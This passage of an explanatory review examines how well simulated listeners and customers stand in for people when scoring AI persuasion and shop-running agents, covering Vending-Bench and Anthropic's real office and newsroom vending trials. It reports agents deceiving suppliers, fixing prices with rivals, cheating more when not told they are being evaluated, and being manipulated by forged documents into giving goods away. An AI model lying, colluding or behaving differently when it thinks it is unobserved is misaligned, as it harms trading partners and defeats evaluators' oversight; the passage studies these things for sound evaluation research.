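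The researchers sorted 84 people who discussed whether social media are making people stupid into two clusters, based on their sequences of ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 44 people in one cluster moved an average of only 0.04 towards the agent's position. The 40 in the other moved 0.44, mostly early in the conversation, and then drifted part of the way back. The overall average of about 0.23 describes neither group well.

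The two clusters may not be two kinds of people. The researchers set the sorting method to find two clusters, and it would have found two even if responses had varied smoothly. Some participants also had more room to move, because GPT-5 argued against the claim whenever a participant's belief was above the midpoint. Someone who began at 0.95 could therefore move much further than someone who began at 0.55. Participants who began with a stronger belief in the claim were indeed more likely to be in the cluster that moved a lot.

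### How the Bayesian listener updates its beliefs

Moore, Goodman and colleagues then built a simulated listener that stores its beliefs in a Bayesian network, a set of linked statements with a probability for every combination of true and false. One statement is the claim under debate, and the others are related beliefs, such as whether short videos reduce people's attention spans. Language models wrote the statements and links and supplied the initial probabilities, so this structure doesn't come from human data.

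A language model splits each message from the agent into arguments. It then estimates how strongly each argument supports the agent's goal (p, from 0 to 1), how relevant it is to each belief (r, from 0 to 1), and how much it relies on logic, emotion or authority. Each simulated listener responds to only one of these three kinds of appeal, which determines the argument's weight φ for that listener.

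The program then calculates a force f and a direction u:

f = φr / 3 and u = 2(p − 0.5).

If u is positive, it multiplies the probability of every combination in which the belief is true by 1 + fu. If u is negative, it divides by 1 + f|u| instead. It then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.

For example, suppose the agent wants to strengthen a belief that has a probability of 0.50, and makes an argument with φ = 1.5, r = 0.8 and p = 0.9. Then f = 0.4, u = 0.8 and the multiplier is 1.32. The belief's probability rises to 1.32 / 2.32, or about 0.57. If the claim under debate has a probability of 0.80 when this belief is true and 0.40 when it is false, the listener's support for the claim rises from 0.60 to about 0.63.

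Finally, a language model writes the listener's reply from the updated probabilities, the conversation so far and the list of arguments.

The Bayesian calculation is systematic, but its inputs are a model's judgments about the message. The calculation also keeps no record of the arguments it has already counted, so if the agent repeated an argument and the model gave it the same scores, the listener's belief would shift again. Any resistance to repetition must therefore come from the model's scoring.

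### What the human-likeness score measures

GPT-5.4 read 50 conversations with each kind of listener, together with the belief reports, and rated how human the listener seemed from 0 to 100. Real people scored 80.0 on average and the Bayesian listener 81.3. An ordinary simulated listener, a language model with simple instructions, scored 64.7. Adding a description of the belief network to its instructions did not help (64.2).

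These scores show that the judge could tell ordinary simulated listeners from people to some extent, and that the Bayesian listener lacked the same telltale signs. They don't show that the Bayesian listener changes its mind when a person would. The judge is a language model, and it gave real people only 80 points out of 100. A listener can also produce a believable conversation and series of ratings while responding to the wrong arguments.

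The Bayesian listener did hardly any better than the ordinary versions in a more direct check. The researchers started each simulated listener with the beliefs of a real participant. After the conversation, they compared its beliefs with those of another person who had started from similar beliefs. The average error was 0.143 for the Bayesian listener and 0.145 for both ordinary versions. Using one real person to predict another gave a slightly larger error, 0.151.

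Simulated listeners can beat a real person on this measure without being realistic, because the measure doesn't penalise uniformity. Suppose half of all people move by 0.04 and half by 0.44. A simulated listener that always moves by 0.24, which no real person does, is wrong by 0.20 every time. A randomly chosen person, used to predict another, is right half the time and wrong by 0.40 the other half, so the average error is also 0.20.

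### Persuaded by repetition

Which agents looked persuasive depended heavily on the type of listener. Moore, Goodman and colleagues tested five advanced models and a "naive" program that simply stated in every message that the claim was true or false. The naive program ranked second of the six with the ordinary simulated listener, first when that listener also had a description of the belief network, and last with the Bayesian listener.

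The naive program also moved ordinary listeners further on average than GPT-5 did. In one conversation about internet censorship, GPT-5's arguments moved the listener by less than 0.01, while the naive program's repetition moved it by 0.89. The researchers treat this as a sign that the listener is unrealistic. That is plausible, but the naive program never talked to people, so its effect on them is unknown. There is also no human ranking of the five advanced models from the same conversations. The simulated rankings contradict one another, so at least some are wrong, but the experiment doesn't show that the Bayesian one is right.

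### The same arguments, judged by models and by forum users

On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster marks it with a delta symbol. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used these marks to compare eight models with people. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Each pair had one reply that had earned a delta and one from the same discussion that had not. Each model played the original poster, read one reply at a time, and decided whether that reply had changed its mind.

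The models agreed with the posters only slightly more often than chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.08 for GPT-4o mini to 0.18 for GPT-5.5. Because exactly half of the replies had succeeded, these values mean the models were right 54% to 59% of the time. The models agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters, so averaging several of them would not necessarily remove their shared errors.

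The models erred in different directions. The published error rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was persuaded by about 80% of the replies and GLM-4.7 by about 33%, while the posters were persuaded by 50%.

Chen and colleagues also asked each model to act as an outside observer and predict whether the poster would change their mind. All eight models became harder to convince. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 80% of the replies as the poster but only about 20% as the observer, although the arguments were the same. The researchers suggest that a model addressed as the poster is under more pressure to agree with the person it is talking to. Whatever the cause, a designer can make Flash-Lite too hard to convince instead of too easy by changing the role in its instructions.

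Whether a model seems too easy or too hard to persuade also depends on the sample. The researchers chose the replies so that half had succeeded, and in that sample GLM-4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both looked too hard to persuade. If only 5% of replies had succeeded and the models' error rates stayed the same, GLM-4.7 would accept about 27% of replies, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite would accept about 18% even as an observer. Both would then be too easy to persuade.

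The human data also have flaws. A missing delta doesn't prove that a reply failed, because the poster may have changed their mind only after further discussion. A delta can mark anything from a small concession to a complete reversal. These problems probably lower the measured agreement, but they can't explain why the same model gives such different answers in its two roles.

The models and the posters also responded to different features of the text. Replies that shared fewer words with the original post were more likely to persuade the posters but less likely to persuade the models. An agent selected for persuading these simulated listeners could therefore learn to reuse too many of the other person's words.

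### Nine tests that disagree about who is persuasive

Dementaviciute and colleagues ran 15 models through nine published tests, with GPT-4.1 mini as the simulated listener wherever a test needed one. Seven models came first on at least one test. The researchers excluded one test from most of their analysis because its results were unreliable. For each of the other eight, the table shows how closely its ranking of the models correlates with the average ranking from the remaining tests and with the models' general ability on two standard benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and −1 means it is reversed.

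| Test | What the score records | Match with other tests | Match with general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justify a choice between two arguments | Judge's verdict | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Argue for eating less meat | Stated intention | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Argue for a debatable opinion | Stated belief | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Make a text more persuasive | Score from a model trained on human judgments | 0.54 | 0.58 |
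| Get the listener to say a secret word unnoticed | Whether the listener says it | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Win agreement to a harmless request | Judge's rating | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Obtain money as a con artist | Amount handed over | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| Argue for a false answer | Listener's answer | −0.37 | −0.57 |

The average correlation between pairs of these eight tests was only 0.25. The five tests of open argument correlated moderately with one another (0.56). The three tests of manipulation (the secret word, the con artist and the false answer) barely correlated with one another (0.03) or with the other five (0.06). With only eight tests, this split could be due to chance. Among the five most advanced models, which concern regulators most, the average correlation was zero, so the choice of test could determine which of them looks most persuasive.

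Part of the disagreement comes from models that refuse to manipulate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five tests of open argument but in the bottom two on all three tests of manipulation. It refused every game involving the secret word. When the researchers excluded refusals and empty answers instead of scoring them as zero, the average correlation rose to 0.34.

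That correction misses indirect refusals. When told to argue for a false answer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the falsehood in 64% of its attempts. When it argued as told, it convinced the listener 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% for all the models. A capable model can therefore score low on such a test because it is unwilling to deceive.

Dementaviciute and colleagues argue that comparisons with people cannot establish whether all these tests measure a single ability called persuasiveness. Only some of the tests have been compared with people. Agreement was strong for tests that score written arguments but mixed for tests that measure changes in belief or behaviour. Results with people also vary with the model, the topic and the design of the conversation.

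This is a good reason to doubt that any one number describes how persuasive a model is. Researchers could still validate a particular test for a particular purpose, such as predicting how far an agent would shift British voters' views on ten policies.

### Real listeners and real donations

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured AI's effect on real listeners in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford that covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. To separate persuasion from changes that would have happened anyway, the researchers compared the results with those of a control group that chatted about something unrelated.

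AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did and by 8.2 points more than ordinary participants did. The debaters had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions, had researched the topics in advance and could win cash prizes. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

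AI's lead over the debaters disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length, written at human speed. PersuasionTrace also limited GPT-5's messages, to 300 characters, so its listeners never read the long ones that AI normally sent in the British study. A simulated listener that reacts realistically to short messages may not do so with long ones.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, they detected no effect on a new decision about four and a half months later. A simulated test that ends with the conversation does not measure how long a change of mind would last.

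The study did not use simulated listeners, so it can't show whether they would have given AI a higher or lower score. But it does show that a poor result in a simulated test is weak evidence that AI cannot persuade people. Claude Fable 5.1 raised almost nothing from the simulated target because it refused nearly every con-artist conversation, while Claude Opus 4.6 raised real money for charity.

### Too easy, too hard or in the wrong order?

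The clearest example of a listener that is too hard to persuade is a scripted program, not a language model playing a person. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people and OpenAI's o3 try to persuade the program to choose one of three policies. The program answered questions about its knowledge and preferences but volunteered nothing, and it changed its choice only when new facts made another policy fit its preferences better. When persuaders had to discover those preferences themselves, people succeeded 29% of the time and o3 6%.

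The researchers then replaced the program with people who were assigned the same preferences. Human persuaders succeeded 34% of the time and o3 51%, so the scripted listener had lowered o3's score by 45 points. The ranking also reversed, with o3 now above the human persuaders, but its lead came from only 87 conversations and could be chance.

Simulated listeners can also match people on average without matching them individually. Han, Du and colleagues' *Ψ-Bench* (2026) uses simulated listeners based on detailed personal profiles. In one comparison, the same agent talked with five people and with simulated versions of them. A judge model rated the agent's persuasive effect at 4.94 out of 9 with the people and 4.77 with the simulations, but the correlation between matched conversations was only about 0.45. Because the comparison used one agent, it can't show whether the simulations would rank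 several agents correctly.

Whether simulated listeners are easier or harder to persuade than people therefore depends on the model, its instructions and how the test counts success. There is stronger evidence that they respond to different arguments than people do, because their reactions matched people's poorly even when the average was nearly right. This makes tests with simulated listeners likely to misrank AI persuaders, but none of these studies ranked several persuaders with both simulated and real listeners.

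Researchers could settle the question by testing the same agents on the same topics with people and simulated listeners. Hackenburg and colleagues already have much of the human data, including results for six AI models and each participant's starting opinion. Simulated listeners could start with those opinions and talk to the same models under the same limits on length and time. Testing a second group of people would show how closely one human ranking of the agents predicts another, and including a naive persuader would show whether repetition sways people as it sways some models. Researchers would also need to record donations or other actions, because an agent may change people's stated opinions without changing their behavior.

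To rank agents that differ by only a point or two, the experiment would probably need thousands of human conversations for each agent. The comparison with the debaters included 1,030 of their conversations, and its margin of error was still 1.5 points either way.

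## A simulated shop and a real one: Vending-Bench and Project Vend

A shopkeeper has to bargain with suppliers, set prices and resist customers who want free goods, month after month. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has put language models in charge of both simulated and real vending machines. The early models did much better in simulation. One of the company's founders attributes this mainly to the human customers, but the simulated and real shops also differed in other ways.

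### Model suppliers and formula customers

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives each agent $500 and a simulated vending machine that costs $2 a day to run. The agent finds products and wholesalers online, orders by email, and instructs a second agent to stock the machine, collect the cash and change the prices. The agent's score is its final net worth, including unsold stock valued at cost.

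Language models play the suppliers. When the agent writes to a wholesaler that exists in the real world, the program looks up information about that business and GPT-4o writes the reply. No model plays the customers. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* has AI bots acting as customers, but Backlund and Petersson describe a demand formula. GPT-4o only supplies three numbers for each product: a reference price, the daily sales at that price, and the price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. In its simplest form, the formula is

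sales = base sales × [1 + elasticity × (price − reference price) / reference price].

The program then adjusts the result for the weekday, month, weather and variety of products, and adds some noise.

Suppose a can of soda costs the agent $0.80 and has a reference price of $2, base sales of 10 and an elasticity of −1.5. At $2, the agent sells 10 cans a day and makes a profit of $12. At $3, it sells an average of 2.5 cans a day and makes $5.50. Customers never argue about prices, and the agent can learn the most profitable price by trial and error.

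Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs. A human volunteer who played once, for five hours, finished with $844. But Sonnet increased its net worth in only three of its five runs. In another, it tried to stock goods that hadn't arrived yet, decided to close the business, and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee kept coming out of its account.

### The shop in Anthropic's office

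In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs opened a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace chat app. Andon Labs staff restocked the shop and, without telling Claudius, also acted as its wholesaler.

According to Anthropic, the shop lost money. Its value fell most sharply when Claudius bought a lot of tungsten cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. An employee had jokingly asked for a cube of the very heavy metal, and others then wanted cubes too. Customers also talked Claudius into issuing discount codes, which other customers used to get their own prices lowered. It gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount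 in a shop where 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

It made some mistakes without any persuasion from customers. For a while, it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. It sold Coke Zero for $3 beside a fridge where employees could get it free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. It also passed up an easy profit when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15. The simulation's demand formula doesn't include such offers, so a simulation could also understate the profit of an agent that is good at spotting them.

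Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 ran the shop as Claudius. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, browse suppliers' websites, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering. It also had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. New shops opened in New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

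A second AI agent, Seymour Cash, acted as Claudius's chief executive. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic attributes more of the improvement to the compulsory checks than to Seymour, and thinks the business may have made money despite its chief executive. The staff who were its customers had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which may explain some of the improvement.

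### Three weeks in a newsroom

In November 2025, Anthropic let journalists at the Wall Street Journal try the system. Joanna Stern's account of the trial, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished, describes two versions of the agent.

The first Claudius ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It followed the rules strictly while only a handful of colleagues could talk to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. One of them spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a day of free goods. Another invented a company rule about disclosing someone's identity and told Claudius to stop charging in order to comply, so it cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. According to Futurism, Claudius had started with $1,000 and was soon more than $1,000 in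 the red.

After a week, Anthropic brought in Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. The new version refused price cuts for a while. The journalist who had invented the Soviet backstory then produced a forged company document and the minutes of an imaginary board meeting, according to which the board had suspended Seymour's authority and all sales for profit. Claudius passed the claim on, Seymour eventually accepted it, and everything was free again.

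### What a demand formula leaves out

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told PYMNTS that the biggest reason simulation and reality differed was that human customers could talk to the agent. The trials give his view some support, because the customers did several things that a demand formula cannot.

Customers at the real shop shared information, so one person's discount became the next person's argument for getting one. They came back after a refusal, claimed authority they didn't have, and tested limits for fun by asking for things they didn't need. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), which covers seven real machines and more than 500 users, describes several attempts to fool the agent on most days at every site. One agent held a "happy hour" and agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. It later estimated that its happy-hour orders would have cost about $493,000 to fill and brought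 in $40. People also copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and got an agent to agree to sell MacBooks for $5 each. Nobody received a laptop, because a person had to approve every purchase.

Customers also sometimes helped by giving advice, which a demand formula can't do. One warned the happy-hour agent that the offer was unsustainable, and the agent later cancelled the orders.

Because the formula never asks for anything, it cannot distinguish a firm agent from a pushover. Suppose both charge $2 for the soda described earlier, but the pushover gives a 25% discount to anyone who asks and a free can to anyone who persists. Both make $12 a day in simulation. Now suppose that of ten real customers, three pay in full, five ask for a discount and two persist. The pushover makes

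3 × $1.20 + 5 × $0.70 − 2 × $0.80 = $5.50.

If the same ten people would also have bought from the firm agent, that agent still makes $12. The simulation would then overstate the pushover's score by $6.50 a day and show a tie between two agents of very different quality.

Sharing makes things worse in a way that an average customer cannot represent. In the Colonel Blotto tournaments, a strategy's score was an average over its opponents, so each opponent had only a small effect. In the newsroom, one person's invented rule made the whole machine free for everybody. If each of n customers has an independent probability q of finding such a trick, the probability that at least one of them does is

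1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q at 2%, that comes to about 10% for five customers and 76% for seventy. This may partly explain why Claudius held out against a handful of colleagues but gave in to a full newsroom. A test with simulated customers in separate conversations could reproduce each customer's behavior correctly and still miss this difference.

### Tougher suppliers in Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a revised simulation that draws on the company's experience with real vending machines. Suppliers may quote unreasonable prices or try a bait-and-switch, and honest ones also bargain. Deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The agent runs the shop for a simulated year, and its score is its final bank balance.

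Most of these additions concern suppliers, whereas the most colourful failures in the real shops came from customers, who pooled discount codes and forged board minutes. The simulated customers now demand refunds but do neither of these things, and sales still depend on the price, weekday, season and weather.

Scores have risen quickly. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led in mid-November with $16,484, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with $15,515. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make roughly $63,000, so the best model earns about a quarter of that.

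These scores measure how well an agent buys and plans, but they are weak evidence of how it would cope in a newsroom. Futurism compared the journalists' trial with Claude Opus 4.6's later success in simulation and called the new model a major improvement. The model may well have been better, but its simulated customers couldn't have tried what the journalists did.

The simulated suppliers can also reward behaviour that might fail with people. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 asked its supplier for a discount, and the supplier refused. It then told a rival supplier that it was already paying the lower prices, and the rival matched them. A human wholesaler might have believed this too, or might have asked for an invoice or known the market better. But lying isn't necessary for a high score, since GPT-6 Astra made over $6,000 more than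 Opus 5.5 and Andon Labs never caught it in a lie.

Another difficulty is that some agents realise the shop isn't real. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628. It remembered from the original paper that every product has an elasticity, a reference price and base sales. 新智元 reports that the model mistook a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. It placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices, so it paid about 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs attributes only part of its poor result to this caution.

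Suspicion may have had the opposite effect on Claude Opus 4.6, which fixed prices with its competitors in a multi-agent version of the test. Andon Labs researchers say in a news report carried by Radio Royal that it probably did so because it had worked out that it was in a simulation.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested the effect of such knowledge more directly, in a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt opened with a line stating that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same line hardly affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). This was a quick experiment on one task, but it suggests that a model may run a real shop differently from a simulated one even if the customers behave identically.

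### How much of the difference came from the customers?

| | Vending-Bench | First office shop | Newsroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (best of nine models) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then Sonnet 4.5 with a chief executive |
| Customers | Demand formula | Anthropic staff | Nearly 70 journalists |
| Length | Up to 2,000 messages | About a month | Three weeks |
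| Number of runs | Five per model | One | One, with an upgrade after a week |
| Result | $2,218 on average, from $500 | Lost money | More than $1,000 in the red with the first version |

No two columns differ only in their customers. The real shops used different models, instructions and tools from the simulation, and people had to move the goods. The newsroom machine had no locks or sensors and relied on customers' honesty. In the first office shop, Andon Labs staff also replaced the simulated suppliers.

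One real shop's loss is weak evidence of a gap between simulated and real results, because two of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's five simulated runs also failed to increase its net worth. The kinds of failure are more informative. In simulation, agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in pointless loops. In the real shops, they repeatedly agreed to requests that no simulated customer could have made. This difference supports Petersson's explanation for part of the loss, but not for the mistakes Claudius made unprompted.

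The newsroom came closest to a natural experiment, because the same model ran the same machine for a handful of people and then for nearly 70. It became far more generous after the group grew. But its conversation history grew at the same time, and Anthropic and Andon Labs suggest that the longer history may have made it lose track of its goals. They also say that the model had fewer guardrails than the public versions of Claude.

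Different groups of people also got very different results from similar agents. By late 2025, Anthropic's own shops mostly avoided weekly losses with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash, while the journalists got everything for free from the same pairing. The journalists were testing the system, and Anthropic admits that its own staff are "not entirely typical customers". Andon Labs accepts that placing machines in technology companies gives up some realism in exchange for more attempts to break them. Shoppers who just wanted a drink would probably have cost Claudius less than either group. The real shops may therefore understate how well an agent would do in an ordinary workplace, while the formula overstates it.

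More recent models have so far had little success with other kinds of real business. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lets models invent companies and compete for real profit. Its early listings include a funeral-programme printer with two sales and a loss of $503, and a Santa-themed business with four sales and a loss of $177. Their immediate problem is a lack of customers, so people tricking the models can't be the only reason simulated profits fail to carry over to real businesses.

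### An experiment that changes only the customers

To isolate the effect of having human customers, researchers would need to run many copies of one shop and assign customers to them at random. Every copy would have the same model, instructions, tools, starting cash, suppliers and duration. An online shop would be easiest, because the same staff could handle every delivery. Participants would need a real budget and would keep whatever they bought, so that a discount was worth having. The table shows five possible groups of customers, each with one more feature than the group above it.

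| Customers | What the change from the previous row would measure |
|---|---|
| Demand formula | – |
| Simulated people in private chats | The effect of customers who can talk |
| Real people in private chats | The effect of replacing simulated people with real ones |
| Real people in a shared channel | The effect of sharing tricks and discount codes |
| Real people in a shared channel, with a prize for getting free goods | The effect of deliberate probing |

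The researchers would first have to sell the same products at fixed prices, with no chat, and fit both the formula and the simulated people's budgets to the results. Otherwise the real people might spend more or less simply because they liked different snacks. The agent should also receive the same information about its customers in every shop, since signs of a test may change how the model acts. A sixth group, of simulated people in a shared channel, would show whether simulators can reproduce how a trick spreads.

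Such an experiment would need many participants, because customers in a shared channel affect one another, so 70 customers in one shop count as one observation. If the difference between two groups were as large as the typical variation between shops, each group would need about 16 shops, by a standard calculation, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 70 people per shop, each group of real customers would need 1,120 participants. Testing both a firm agent and an accommodating one, to see whether their ranking changes, would double that number.

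## Why the distortions arise, and how to correct and check for them

Running identical shops with simulated and real customers would measure the score gap but not explain it. Researchers have proposed several causes: the way companies train assistants, the use of one model to play everyone, and models' memorization of famous games. The right remedy depends on the cause. For instance, telling a simulated player to be less agreeable won't help if it is repeating a memorized textbook answer.

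### Assistants in the role of people

Companies train chat models to be helpful assistants, which should go along with what somebody else wants. A simulated person is usually one of these models instructed to play the opposite role, such as a customer who should stick to what they want.

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, measured how often models playing users slip back into acting like assistants. In one test, GPT-4o played a user who asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o avoided answering only 39% of the time. In another test, the assistant couldn't answer and suggested a different topic, and GPT-4o stuck to its question 71% of the time. It also hardly ever recognised when the real user had left the conversation. A counterpart that drops its goal so easily would make an agent look more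 persuasive than it is.

Naous and colleagues' figures support the claim that better assistants don't reliably make better user simulators, but not their stronger conclusion that better assistants make worse ones. GPT-4o mini stayed in the user's role 80% of the time, twice as often as the more capable GPT-4o, but GPT-4o did better on three of the six measures. The larger of two Llama assistants also did better on three of the six, two of them by tiny margins. A test designer therefore can't expect to get a more lifelike simulated customer just by choosing a stronger model.

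The best evidence that assistant training causes the distortions comes from another part of the study, in which the researchers trained their own user simulators on about 344,000 real conversations. Some simulators started as base models, which have only learned to predict text, and others as models that already had assistant training. The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between when it predicts what a real user wrote, so lower is better. The simulators that started as base models did better. Among these, the larger simulator beat the smaller one (7.4 against 10.3), but among those that started as assistants, the larger one did worse (27.3 against 18.5). Both kinds learned from the same conversations, so some effect of the earlier training must have remained.

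Training for helpfulness is a better explanation of how simulated customers talk than of how models play games. Developers trained all 25 models in Affonso's comparison as assistants, yet some rarely cooperated and others usually did. Some newer models may treat a game as a problem to solve, which would fit the strong play in rock-paper-scissors and the absence of price bubbles, but this is speculative.

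### How preference training narrows the range of answers

In preference training, people or other models compare a model's answers, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. The usual method maximises the average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The ideal solution gives answer y the probability

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β),

where p₀ is its original probability, r is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty.

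Suppose a simulated seller originally accepts a low offer half the time, and raters slightly prefer acceptance because it is friendlier. If acceptance earns 0.5 more reward and β is 0.2, the odds of acceptance rise by a factor of exp(0.5/0.2), or about 12. The seller now accepts 92% of the time instead of 50%, so a mild preference among raters has made it both more cooperative and more uniform.

There is plenty of evidence that models' answers vary less than people's. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites six studies that found this. There is less evidence that preference training is the cause. Naous and colleagues measured how varied the wording was in the opening messages of conversations. GPT-4o scored 74% when playing the user, real users scored 94%, and the researchers' own simulator, UserLM, scored 95%. But GPT-4o and UserLM differ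 in much more than preference training. A cleaner test would compare the range of offers the same model accepts when bargaining before and after that training.

### One model in every seat

A model with a wide range of answers still doesn't make a varied population if it plays everyone, because the players then differ only by luck. When each player makes T independent choices, the variance of their cooperation rates is

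variance of personal tendencies + average of p(1 − p) / T,

where p is a player's own chance of cooperating. Identical players have only the second term, which shrinks as the game gets longer.

Applying this formula to the networked prisoner's dilemma, again assuming 50 rounds, separates differences in players' personal tendencies from chance variation. These tendencies had a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points among the students on the lattice and under 3 points among the simulated players. The figures are rough because players' choices in one round depend on the previous round, but that dependence can't explain such a large difference.

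*CollabBench* (2026) paired agents with simulated partners on household tasks and in a cooking game. When the partners had varied personalities, the household tasks took 9.3% more steps and the cooking scores fell by 23.1%. Some of these partners were anxious and indecisive, so the average partner was probably harder to work with as well as less predictable. No people took part in this comparison, so it can't show which set of partners gave the more accurate score.

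One response is to add differences between people from outside the language model. In Lin, Tian and colleagues' *CrowdLLM* (2025), a language model supplies a reference answer, a second generative model supplies each simulated person's bias, and a program blends the two. The researchers report a good match to human data in crowdsourcing, voting and product ratings, but none of those tasks involves an opponent who reacts. Extra variation also isn't enough by itself. The random players in the networked game widened the spread without making anyone's play more human.

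### Games that models have read about

A model that recognises a game may give the textbook answer instead of the one a person would give, as may have happened in the beauty contest. Memorisation can't explain all unrealistic play, though, since GPT-4 was just as rigid in the less familiar 11–20 game.

Memorization also makes a simulator hard to check. If the human results were in its training data, it can reproduce them and still fail to predict how people play a new game. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies that compared models with human subjects. Only one of those studies tested the models' predictions on new scenarios.

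One way around this problem is to define a large family of games and have people play a random sample of them, as Manning and Horton did with variations on the 11–20 game. Even if a model has memorised some of these games, its average error on the sample is a fair estimate of its average error across the whole family. The estimate doesn't apply to games outside the family.

### Customers who digress, lose patience or ask for the impossible

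The most direct way to correct simulated customers who are too cooperative is to build in difficult behaviour. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) simulated four kinds of difficult customer: those who ask for services the agent can't provide, wander off the subject, get angry at delays, or send very short or half-finished messages. Separate model components produce these behaviours, and another tracks which facts the customer has passed on. The researchers discarded and reran any conversation in which the agent never received all the information it needed.

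The table shows the success rates of five agents on 157 τ-bench tasks.

| Agent | Cooperative | Unavailable services | Digressing | Impatient | Incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 45.5% | 41.7% | 39.5% | 45.1% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 41.4% | 36.8% | 32.3% | 37.6% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 27.9% | 26.6% | 20.4% | 24.8% | 30.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 21.8% | 18.5% | 14.7% | 17.8% | 16.4% |
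| GPT-4.1 nano | 12.0% | 10.0% | 6.8% | 8.8% | 8.0% |

Digressions lowered agents' success rates the most, by an average of 29% relative to their rates with cooperative customers, across these tasks and a set of travel bookings. Impatient customers made every agent apologise far more, which used up steps it needed for the task. Combining behaviours lowered success more than either did alone. When customers both digressed and lost patience, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate fell to 33.8%.

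All five agents looked better with cooperative customers than with difficult ones, but their order is the same in every column, and none of the four behaviours changed it on the travel bookings either. However, the agents were far apart in performance, and more closely matched ones might have changed order.

Describing the behaviours in the prompt had less effect than using separate components to produce them. On the travel bookings, GPT-4.1 mini succeeded 87.6% of the time when the simulator's prompt told it to digress and send incomplete messages, compared with 76.1% when separate components produced the same behaviours. Nine annotators judged how realistic the conversations seemed and preferred the version with components in about 70% of comparisons. The study includes no success rates with real customers.

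It also doesn't measure how often real customers behave in these ways, which strongly affects any estimate of an agent's score. If one customer in ten digressed and the rest cooperated, GPT-4.1 mini would solve 44.9% of the τ-bench tasks, hardly less than the original 45.5%. If every customer digressed, its score would fall by more than 5 points. These simulated customers are therefore better for finding an agent's weaknesses than for predicting its success.

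Simulated difficult customers can also be useful in training. A small Qwen model that learned only from conversations with cooperative customers succeeded with 91.6% of such customers but only 61.2% of those who asked for unavailable services. Adding difficult customers to its training raised the second figure to 85.7% without lowering the first. The customers in the final test were also simulated, so the gain may be smaller with real people.

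### Keeping a simulated person in character

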